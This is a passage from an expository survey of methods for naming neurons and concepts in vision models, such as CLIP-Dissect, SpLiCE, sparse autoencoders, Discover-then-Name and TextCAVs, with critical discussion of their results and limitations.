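The product alone would still select "photo". But "photo" fits the other neuron's images equally well, so the penalty removes its advantage and the label becomes "stripes".

WPMI requires a decision about how many images belong in B, and the right number may differ between neurons. SoftWPMI replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability of membership:

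$$\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1+p(x\in B_k)\,(p(t_m\mid x)-1)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

with the same change inside p(t). An image with membership 0 contributes log 1 = 0, and one with membership 1 contributes log p(t | x), as in WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng let membership fall from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. Because membership never reaches 1, a single badly fitting image can't rule out a word. At rank 100, even an image with p(t | x) = 0 multiplies the product by 0.03, not by zero.

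The method is fast because it needs only one pass through CLIP for all the neurons. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, took under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

### Results on class neurons and hidden neurons

The final layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, so each neuron's right label is known. Oikarinen and Weng tested the similarity functions on the 1,000 class neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of neurons that received exactly the right name, for three sets of probing images. Rank reorder, the fourth function, checks whether the word's scores put the images in the same order as the neuron's activations.

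| Similarity function | ImageNet | Broden | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8 | 57.5 | 36.3 |
| WPMI | 87.0 | 47.1 | 23.8 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0 | 70.5 | 46.2 |

The 95.0% result was striking in 2022, but the conditions were nearly ideal. Each neuron had been trained to respond to one class, the vocabulary contained that class's name, and the probing images included 50 examples of it. A hidden neuron isn't trained to respond to a particular class, so it may respond to several things, or to something that no word on the list describes. Oikarinen and Weng had also chosen at least the WPMI settings based on results from this same layer. When they replaced the class names with the 20,000 common words, the average text similarity between label and true name fell from 0.97 to 0.53.

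Two evaluators judged the labels of 500 hidden neurons chosen at random from two networks. For each neuron, they looked at the ten images that activated it most strongly and said whether the label matched them, scored as 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no". The average score was 0.655. The paper describes this as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, but many partial matches could produce the same average. Averages by layer ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 and were highest in the first layer.

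In a larger study added later, crowdworkers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. They rated randomly chosen words 2.61, so part of the labels' score was probably noise. Both studies used only the images that activated each neuron most strongly. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, the labels still matched most images in the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label.

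### Labels without examples and neurons without a clear concept

CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron correctly without any picture of what the neuron detects. When the probing images were the CIFAR-100 training images, which include no birds or dogs, it found the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons and the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. It correctly labelled the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The likely reason is that CLIP and the classifier respond to similar heron-like features, such as a colour or an outline, in pictures of other things. A person who saw only the dolphins would probably reject the correct label.

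These associations can also produce wrong labels. A neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same network, was labelled "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another was labelled "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. Because CLIP-Dissect keeps only the average of each activation map, it loses where in the picture the neuron responded. It missed a neuron that responded to white backgrounds. Network Dissection keeps the location of each response, which helps with simple patterns.

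*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the "zebra" error. It proposes choosing labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia instead of a list of common words. A logical reasoning program searches the hierarchy for a class that covers the objects in images that activate a neuron but not the objects in images that don't. This makes the choice of label easy to trace, but the method also needs people to annotate the objects.

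CLIP-Dissect also labels neurons without a clear concept. It labelled one first-layer neuron "music", though human annotators couldn't find a concept for it. Oikarinen and Weng therefore suggest a SoftWPMI cut-off of 0.16. Among their 500 judged neurons, this was the lowest value above which labels scored at least 0.75 on average. Labels at or below it averaged 0.53. By this standard, 69.7% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and 77.8% of those in the ResNet-50 were interpretable.

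The cut-off helps discard doubtful labels but is less suitable for deciding whether a neuron has one meaning. Similarity can be low because the neuron responds to unrelated things, the vocabulary lacks the right word, or CLIP doesn't recognise the concept. A neuron can also pass if its top images match a word but the images that activate it more weakly do not.

### Labelling with multimodal language models

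Newer methods use language models to write free-text labels, as MILAN did, but without training a special captioning model. Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, first crops strongly activating images to the region where the neuron responds. An image-captioning model describes the images and crops, and GPT-3.5 summarises what the captions have in common in five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron. The generated pictures can reveal that a candidate fits the original images only by coincidence. When crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated a ResNet-50 neuron, along with four labels, they preferred Describe-and-Dissect's label in 51% of cases and CLIP-Dissect's in 23%.

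A method that writes labels in free text can still give a neuron a label that doesn't fit. In a classifier of satellite images, 42% of the neurons in one layer received labels containing "fishing", but removing them did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes. Perhaps these neurons barely respond to anything, so the method summarises an arbitrary set of images. By contrast, removing the 30% of neurons with labels about pink or purple lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%.

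In another approach, from 2024, a language model runs experiments. The agent MAIA can look at a neuron's top images, generate or edit pictures, and measure the neuron's response to them before choosing a label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid about $65 to label 100 ResNet-50 neurons with MAIA, using GPT-4o. They could not run MAIA with the open models they tried, because those models failed to write working code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA with open models on local hardware and a limit of 25 rounds per unit.

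More elaborate methods have not always produced better labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared five methods on 200 neurons. They showed crowdworkers images from the whole range of each neuron's activations, asked which ones contained the concept in the label, and correlated the answers with the activations. Linear Explanations, which fits a neuron's activations with scores from a CLIP-like model, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both reached 0.12. The researchers say the language-model methods scored lower because they concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their labels too specific for weaker activations, and because the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. The focus on top images would also explain why Describe-and-Dissect did so well in the earlier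 study, where crowdworkers saw only those images.

Several methods from 2026 add images that do not activate the neuron. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) pair each top image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. They then ask a multimodal model what the first group shows that the second does not. On average, 529 of 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model received only the top images. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) uses a similar comparison for satellite images of Uganda, and treats the resulting label as a hypothesis to read together with the images.

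Bouanani and colleagues also use the pairs to choose among candidate labels. From the CLIP vector of each top image, they subtract what it shares with its partner:

$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

where φ is the CLIP vector of an image, scaled to length one, and γ is between 0 and 1. They compare the weighted sum of these vectors with the candidate words. For a neuron that responds to spider webs, methods without this step chose "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all the top images also contained a spider. The subtraction gave "spider web". It can also remove too much: with γ = 1, an elephant neuron received the label "elephant tree", because its partner images showed other animals and the subtraction removed what animals have in common. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

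*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's label. A language model receives a list of labels with the neuron's average activation for each, and proposes a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and LINE adds the neuron's response to the list. The cycle repeats ten times. For one neuron, early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary of ImageNet class names, a rough indication of how often a fixed list lacks the best available label.

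On generated images, Zaigrajew and colleagues report a score of 0.95 for LINE and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, where 0.5 is chance. This test somewhat favours LINE, because the test images come from the same generator that LINE uses in its search. On real images, they correlated each neuron's activations with a CLIP-like model's scores for the neuron's label. LINE again came first, but the correlations were very low: 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE searches for whatever activates a neuron most, so it may explore only one meaning of a neuron that has several. It may also miss the right label in fields such as medical imaging if the image generator can't draw the concept.

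## Writing image embeddings as sums of words or of learned directions

Neuron labelling labels a model's existing units, including those that respond to several unrelated things. Another approach writes an image's embedding as a weighted sum of directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The directions can be the vectors that CLIP's text encoder gives for a list of words. Every term in the sum then has a name, but the sum may miss part of the embedding. A sparse autoencoder can instead learn the directions from many image embeddings, and the researcher looks for names afterwards. The sum then comes close to the original embedding, but some of its terms may have no suitable name.

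### Sums of words: SpLiCE

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, starts from a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs. No two entries have a text similarity above 0.9.

The modality gap makes it hard to write an image vector as a sum of word vectors. In the earlier example of the dog photograph, the image's third coordinate was 0.60 and every word's was −0.60. A sum of those words with positive weights always has a negative third coordinate, so it can't come close to the photograph. SpLiCE therefore centres the image and word vectors by subtracting the average of each kind, then scales the results back to length one. To check what this removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector. The resulting words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics",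 which describe photographs in general rather than the content of a particular one.

Let z be the centred image vector and C a table with one centred word vector per column. SpLiCE looks for the weights w that minimise

$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of words is from the image embedding. The second penalises the total weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty reduces the number of words used because it pushes the weights of less useful words to exactly zero. Minimising that number directly would be a much harder search problem.

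The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of a concept seldom means anything. "Night" might count as negative "day", but "tiger" has no such opposite. CLIP doesn't place opposites in opposite directions either. For 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, while opposite directions would give −1.

As a made-up example, suppose the centred vectors have three coordinates and a photograph of a dog on a beach is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The vocabulary is "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "puppy" at (0.96, 0, 0.28) and "beach" at (0, 1, 0). Their cosines with the photograph are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.60, so ranking by cosine puts "puppy" ahead of "beach", although "puppy" adds almost nothing to "dog". The table shows SpLiCE's objective for four sets of weights with λ = 0.2.

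| Weights | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0.8, beach 0.6 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| dog 0.6, beach 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| puppy 0.57, beach 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| dog 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The second row is the best possible solution. The sum in the first row equals the photograph exactly, but its larger weights add more penalty than the error they remove. Raising λ leaves fewer words. At λ = 0.65 only "dog" remains, and the cosine between the sum and the photograph falls from 0.998 to 0.80.

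### How much the words miss

Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 words per image, partly because people name at most about 20 properties when they describe an object. To measure the loss, they turned each sum of words back into a CLIP vector and classified it by its similarity to the class names. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with 20 to 35 words per image:

| Collection | Original CLIP vector | Sum of words |
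|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects) | 96 | 96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67 | 66 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90 | 86 |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 92 | 83 |

With 512 words per image, the loss disappeared on all three collections tested. But 512 words can preserve nearly all the information whatever they mean, as with the random phrases above, and a sum that long is unreadable as an explanation. Classifiers trained on the sums lost little accuracy even with very few words. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95% with about three words per image, compared with 97% for a classifier trained and tested on the original vectors.

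The sums classify well, but they do not closely match the original vectors. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of sums built from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly not about meaning, and that CLIP's vectors also record things like camera orientation and lighting. This is probably only part of the explanation. Words can describe some of these properties, and SpLiCE's decompositions included "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a picture without colour. ImageNet accuracy also rose considerably when the researchers added class names such as "red-breasted merganser" to the vocabulary, so some of what was missing did have a meaning, which no entry in the original vocabulary expressed.

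The words often describe the images well. For pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the top entries were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". But "doll" was among the top seven for the class "kimono", although every picture in the class showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. The words therefore describe CLIP's embedding of an image, which may differ from what the image shows.

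They also tested whether a word's weight carries information about what the word names. In photographs of celebrities, they set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So these two weights held much of the information about glasses and little about gender, though the weights of other words probably held some information about glasses too.

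### Sums of learned directions: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from data. In the form that Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to CLIP, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

Here x is the image embedding, z now stands for the activations of the latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the two b's are learned offsets. The encoder, W_enc, computes how active each latent is. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is one latent's direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the activations. There are usually several times as many latents as numbers in the embedding.

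Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

which is almost the same objective as SpLiCE's. But SpLiCE keeps the directions fixed and solves for the weights of each image separately, while SAE training adjusts the directions themselves over a large set of images. Nothing in the loss refers to words or to human understanding, so a direction only has to be useful for rebuilding embeddings with small total activation.

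The penalty also shrinks the weights. In the example of the dog on the beach, the exact weights were 0.8 and 0.6, but the best solution under the penalty was 0.6 and 0.4. SAEs trained with this loss likewise underestimate activations, and weak but real concepts may disappear altogether.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. If the encoder gives four latents the values 5, 3, 0.4 and −1, a plain ReLU SAE uses 5, 3 and 0.4, while a TopK SAE with k = 2 uses only 5 and 3. The drawback is that every image gets the same limit on active latents, whether it shows an empty sky or a crowded street.

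The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains with several values of k at once. With k equal to 1, 2 and 4 in the example, it would rebuild the embedding from the 5 alone, then from 5 and 3, then from all the positive values, and minimise a weighted sum of the three errors:

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

The most active latents have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and the others add detail. Zaigrajew and colleagues used values of k from 64 up to the full dictionary. One variant gives the reconstruction errors for all values of k the same weight α, while another, called reverse weighting, lowers the weight from 7 for the smallest k to 1 for the largest, which favours sparser solutions. After training, one can drop the limit on active latents and use every positive activation.

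With reverse weighting and 6,144 latents, the reconstructions missed only 0.7% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures. But on average only 83% of the latents were zero, which left about 1,050 active per picture, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the low activations help with reconstruction but carry little meaning. If so, a person could read only the strongest few latents, though these would not add up to the full reconstruction.

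### Discover-then-Name

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) turned SAE latents into a classifier with named concepts. They trained a ReLU SAE with 8,192 latents on the 1,024-dimensional image vectors of a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. They used the images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, but not the captions.

To name a latent, they compare its direction p, a column of the decoder, with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most common English words and take the closest:

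$$s=\arg\max_{v}\;\cos\bigl(p,\,T(v)\bigr)$$

where T(v) is the text vector of word v. The reasoning is that if only this latent were active, the SAE would output p, so p should resemble the text vector of whatever the latent represents. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, the method needs no probing images at this stage. Among the latents whose directions lay close to a word, the names often suited the most strongly activating images. For "asleep", these showed sleeping animals of different species.

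The last step is to train a linear classifier on the latents' activations, with a penalty that keeps its weights sparse. The same SAE and latent names are used for every dataset. The table gives accuracies in per cent, all with the same CLIP model. Places365 contains photographs of scenes in 365 classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on CLIP's own features | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
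| Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |

The results are good for a set of concepts that isn't tailored to the task. But they aren't evidence that the concepts' names are accurate. The classifier's training doesn't use the names, so shuffling all 8,192 of them wouldn't change the accuracy.

Rao and colleagues therefore also ran an internal survey. They sorted the latents by the cosine between each latent's direction and its name, and drew five from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine neurons from CLIP's image vector, labelled by CLIP-Dissect. Each unit came with its name and twelve strongly activating images from three datasets. The 22 respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether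 the name described it.

The latents scored higher than the neurons for consistency, and their names were generally more accurate. Consistency fell as the cosine fell, and the bottom group was rated poorly. That group represents about a quarter of the dictionary, so many latents may have no recognisable meaning, although five examples are too few for a precise estimate. Respondents saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly, so the ratings don't show what the latents respond to at lower activations.

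The method did less well when tested on labelled images. Rao and colleagues took their vocabulary from the SUN Attribute dataset, which marks 102 attributes in photographs of scenes. They merged latents with the same name and compared each image's predicted attributes with the marked ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If an image has six marked attributes and the method predicts six, of which two are right, the index is 2/10, or 20%. The latents averaged 18.3%, while scoring each attribute directly with CLIP gave 22.0%. Going through named latents therefore lost some accuracy, although an SAE built on CLIP's features would not be expected to hold more information than CLIP.

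Rao and colleagues also edited a classifier by hand. It distinguished land birds from water birds using five latents per class, and in its training images every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. They removed the latents whose names didn't refer to birds, such as "forest" and "beach". Accuracy on a test set without this link between bird and background rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, so the names were good enough to guide a useful change to the classifier.

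### The nearest word always exists

One of the ten latents in the bird classifier was named "clic". Like CLIP-Dissect, the method always returns its best match, even for a direction that means nothing to anyone. If 10,000 word vectors were scattered at random in a space of 768 dimensions, the best cosine with an arbitrary direction would be about 0.14. Real word vectors are not scattered at random, but the best match can still have very little to do with the direction.

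A latent with a clear meaning can also get a poor name if the vocabulary lacks the right word. Rao and colleagues found two latents named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added those phrases to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

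The comparison also assumes that a concept's image direction and text direction are roughly the same. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports counterexamples. An image latent and a text latent for baseball tended to be active together on matching inputs, with a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, where 0 means the same direction. For "policeman", the correlation was 0.63 and the distance 0.50. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), an earlier study of SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space found that most latents were active only for images or only for text. A direction used only for images may have no close counterpart among the word vectors, even if people can easily recognise what activates it.

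### How many latents pass a test

Zaigrajew and colleagues name latents in the same way, using SpLiCE's list of common single words, but accept a name only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cosine between the latent's direction and the word is above 0.42.
2. This cosine is more than twice that of the second-best word.
3. If several words match the same latent, such as "bird" and "birdie", only the strongest match counts.

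In the Matryoshka SAE with reverse weighting, 140 latents passed, out of a dictionary of 6,144. That is 2.3%. The count varied greatly between SAEs trained on the same CLIP embeddings:

| SAE | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 140 | 132 | 121 |
| ReLU, strong penalty (λ = 0.03) | 97 | 31 | 16 |
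| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 8 | 2 | 0 |

A larger dictionary did not produce more valid names. Sparser SAEs generally did better, which fits the idea that sparsity encourages latents to specialise. The number of valid names can't measure how many concepts CLIP represents, because it varied between SAEs while CLIP stayed the same.

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.42 after checking by hand which similarities went with correct names. It is not a general standard either, since it also depends on how the vectors are prepared. When they first subtracted the SAE's offset b_pre from the word vectors, the best similarities were mostly around 0.1 and seldom above 0.2, but the best-matching latent stayed the same for more than 95% of the words.

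A latent that fails the test may still have a clear meaning. The second condition is especially strict because the vocabulary includes translations, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A latent for the colour with a cosine of 0.60 with "blue" and 0.45 with "bleu" would fail because it matches both. In the SAE with 140 valid names, 237 latents met the first and third conditions, so the second removed 97 of them. A latent can also fail because its concept needs a phrase, the list lacks the word, the image direction lies too far from the text direction, or the latent has no single meaning. The test can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show how many of the other 6,004 latents are uninterpretable. Zaigrajew and colleagues also say that the vocabulary prevents definite conclusions.

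Passing is better evidence, but only about the latent's direction. The three conditions don't involve any images, so only a separate check, such as looking at the images and captions that activate a latent most, can show whether it responds to the concept it is named after. For the latent named "smile", which had a cosine of 0.59 with its word, both the images and the captions were about smiling.

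### Names written by multimodal language models

One can also label a latent by showing its images to a multimodal language model instead of comparing its direction with words. PCBM-ReD, the method of Gong and colleagues, trains an SAE on each dataset and takes the 20 images that activate each latent most. A multimodal version of Llama 3.2 describes each image without naming its class. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, then reads the 20 descriptions and proposes ten phrases for what the images have in common. It also rates each phrase from 1 to 10 on whether it describes something visible, helps tell the classes apart and avoids shortcuts such as the background. PCBM-ReD keeps only the phrases that score above 6.

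From here on, PCBM-ReD works more like SpLiCE. It selects phrases one at a time, each time taking the one whose text vector most reduces the error in rebuilding the image vectors. It then writes each image as a weighted sum of the selected phrases and classifies the sum. It uses the latents only to suggest phrases, and the final classifier doesn't contain them.

This decomposition uses far more terms than SpLiCE's, although Gong and colleagues call it sparse. The search for the number of phrases per image starts at 650, for vectors of 768 dimensions, and the weights may be negative. With so many terms, the sums can preserve almost everything in the original vectors, so it is not surprising that average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a classifier on the original features. LaBo averaged 85.72%. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy almost stopped improving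 beyond 300 phrases, and 50 gave reasonable results, so fewer phrases might be enough for many purposes.

The phrases vary in quality. For a correctly classified picture of a Tibetan terrier, one of the three phrases that contributed most was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In a survey of 39 volunteers, PCBM-ReD's explanations scored higher than LaBo's for being visible, describing the image and being clearly linked to the predicted class, except on food. LaBo did better there, probably because processed ingredients are hard to describe without naming the dish. The volunteers judged phrases against pictures, so the survey does not test whether a phrase matches the meaning of the latent it came from.

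*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) names the latents themselves. Its SAE has 32,768 latents and works on individual image patches in the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. That layer comes before the space that images and text share, so comparing directions with word vectors would make little sense. *ConceptScope* first discards latents that never become strongly active and those active in too many images to mean anything specific, which leaves 3,103, or about 9%. GPT-4o then names each remaining latent, at a total cost of about $7. It receives the five images that activate the latent most strongly, with everything blacked out except the region where the latent is active, and describes the concept they share in two or three words.

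To check the names, Choi and Lim gave the same task to a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, and measured how similar the two sets of names were. Their measure was the cosine between the names' text vectors, computed once with CLIP's text encoder and once with an OpenAI text embedding model.

| Name from GPT-4o | Name from LLaVA-NeXT | Cosine, OpenAI | Cosine, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.81 | 0.53 |
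| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| red rooster | rooster | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| curtains | curtains | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all names | | 0.862 | 0.754 |

Choi and Lim describe this as strong agreement, but they give no figure for unrelated names. The average in CLIP's text space is close to the value for "vehicles" and "convertible cars", for which a reader would expect quite different pictures. It is only slightly higher than the 0.72 that Bhalla and colleagues measured between opposites, although they used another version of CLIP. In OpenAI's space, even "textured" and "knitted fringe" score 0.81. The two models' names probably matched in general subject most of the time and in exact concept less often. Both models were given the same five images, so their names could match without fitting the latent's weaker activations.

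There is better evidence that the latents detect concepts than that their names are accurate. Choi and Lim took six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions, and picked the latent that best predicted each label on the training images. On new images, these latents reached an average F1 score of 0.72, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Using LLaVA-NeXT's captions to decide whether each attribute was present gave 0.58. Individual latents can therefore be fairly good detectors of nameable concepts, but Choi and Lim selected them using human labels, not GPT-4o's names.

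## Attaching words to models that were not trained with language

SpLiCE and Discover-then-Name can compare image vectors with word vectors directly because CLIP's two encoders share a space. Most vision models have no text encoder, but CLIP-Dissect can still label their neurons one at a time. Another approach learns a map from the model's whole feature space to a space that contains text, so that any word can be compared with any feature vector. However, a word found this way may come from the map or the text encoder rather than the model.

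### Text-to-Concept: a linear map into CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran the ImageNet training images through a vision model and through CLIP's image encoder, which gave two vectors per image. They then looked for the matrix W and offset b that best predict the second vector from the first:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-g(x)\rVert^2$$

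Here D is the set of images, f(x) is the model's feature vector and g(x) is CLIP's. The fit is ordinary linear regression and needs no captions or class labels. Moayeri and colleagues used a linear map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. To score a concept such as "red food", they put it into several sentences, average CLIP's text vectors for those sentences, and take the cosine between this average and the mapped image features.

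Moayeri and colleagues measured the map's quality with R² and retained accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in the target model's features that the map predicts, and it was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on mapped features, divided by its accuracy on the target model's own features. Many models did well when mapped into CLIP, but maps out of CLIP did worse, which they attribute to CLIP's smaller number of dimensions.

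Matching two models' outputs and matching their features can give different results. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), matching only the outputs can be too loose, while matching the features can be too strict because later layers may ignore some of the differences. Moayeri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained the map to classify ImageNet pictures instead of predicting CLIP's features. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet and fell by about 11 points on unrelated ones.

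With the original map, models could classify images using only the names of the classes. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% on a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores. Most models did little better than chance at reading digits. The models mostly beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours. On photographs marked with 28 attributes, parts of objects were the most reliable and colours the least. The average AUROC was 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

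A concept bottleneck model built on these 28 scores reached 93.8% accuracy on ten classes, but *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 64 random concepts. Comparing pictures of a single class is more informative. Among photographs of American lobsters, those most similar to "red food" showed red food prominently, and those of uncooked lobsters were the least similar. At least in this example, the score therefore depended on more than the class.

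The reverse method, concept-to-text, turns a vector in the vision model into a word. It maps the vector into CLIP's space and passes it to ZeroCap, a captioning method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards text that matches a CLIP vector. Moayeri and colleagues tried it on the final layers of three classifiers, which contain one weight vector per class. Crowdworkers judged the resulting word relevant to pictures of the class in 95% of cases for a ResNet-50, 94% for a Swin transformer and 92% for a DINO transformer. This was a fairly easy test because a general word like "dog" could count as relevant to a particular breed. Each vector also belonged to a single known class, whereas a direction inside the network may have no such clear meaning.

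### TextCAVs: from a sentence to a direction

To test whether an image classifier is sensitive to stripes, one can collect striped and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the activations they produce, and use the direction it finds. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this direction as the concept activation vector (CAV). *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaced the example pictures with text.

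They train a linear map h from CLIP's space to the model's features and another, g, in the opposite direction. Part of the loss trains each map to predict the other model's vector for the same image. The rest trains the maps so that a vector passed through both returns to where it started, and this part also uses text vectors. This second part helps h handle text, but it can't guarantee that h sends a text vector to the right place among the model's features, because g can undo h's errors.

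If t is CLIP's vector for a text and s_k is the model's score for class k, the direction v and the model's sensitivity S are

$$v=h(t),\qquad S_k=\nabla s_k\cdot v$$

where ∇s_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to the features. A positive S means that a small step along v raises the score. In the last layer before the output, the gradient is just the class's weight vector, so the calculation needs no images. The modality gap matters less here than one might expect. If the gap is roughly a constant offset, a linear h adds the same amount to every text's sensitivity for a class and leaves their order unchanged.

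For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the top concepts for "orangutan" included "howler monkey", "macaque" and "gibbon". Nicolson and colleagues took such lists as a sign that the method is reliable. But CLIP also places these words near "orangutan", so the list would look similar whether the grouping came from the classifier or from CLIP.

Their test on chest X-rays is better evidence. From the training data, they removed every patient who had atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker. A model trained on the remaining data could then use devices as a sign of atelectasis. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by sensitivity and read the 50 that ranked highest for atelectasis. For the model trained on the altered data, 44 of the 50 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data. Both rankings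 used the same 5,000 sentences and text encoder, so these can't explain the difference.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a similar use of TextCAVs to find trojans, which are faults the organisers deliberately planted in image classifiers. Here the method ranks concepts by the difference in sensitivity between the altered classifier and a clean one. Nicolson used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans.

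Without such a comparison, a strange result is hard to interpret. One of the top sentences for a healthy X-ray described a fractured wire in the breastbone. Nicolson and colleagues say the cause could be an unexpected feature in the model, an imperfect map or noise in the gradient, and that it is difficult to determine which.

### Labelling the components of a vision transformer

A vision transformer's final vector can be written as a sum of contributions from its components, mainly the attention heads, which pass information between image patches, and the small networks between attention layers. In CLIP, each contribution lies in the space that images share with text, so *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) could describe components in words. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi extended the approach in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations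 via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) to models without a text encoder, including DINOv2 and DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet classes.

They give each component i its own linear map f_i from its contribution c_i to CLIP's space, and train all the maps together to minimise the average over images of

$$1-\cos\Bigl(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\;z_{\text{CLIP}}\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert$$

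The first part is small when the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the image, z_CLIP. The second part pushes each map towards a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. Without this second part, a map could stretch a minor feature of a component until it dominated the label.

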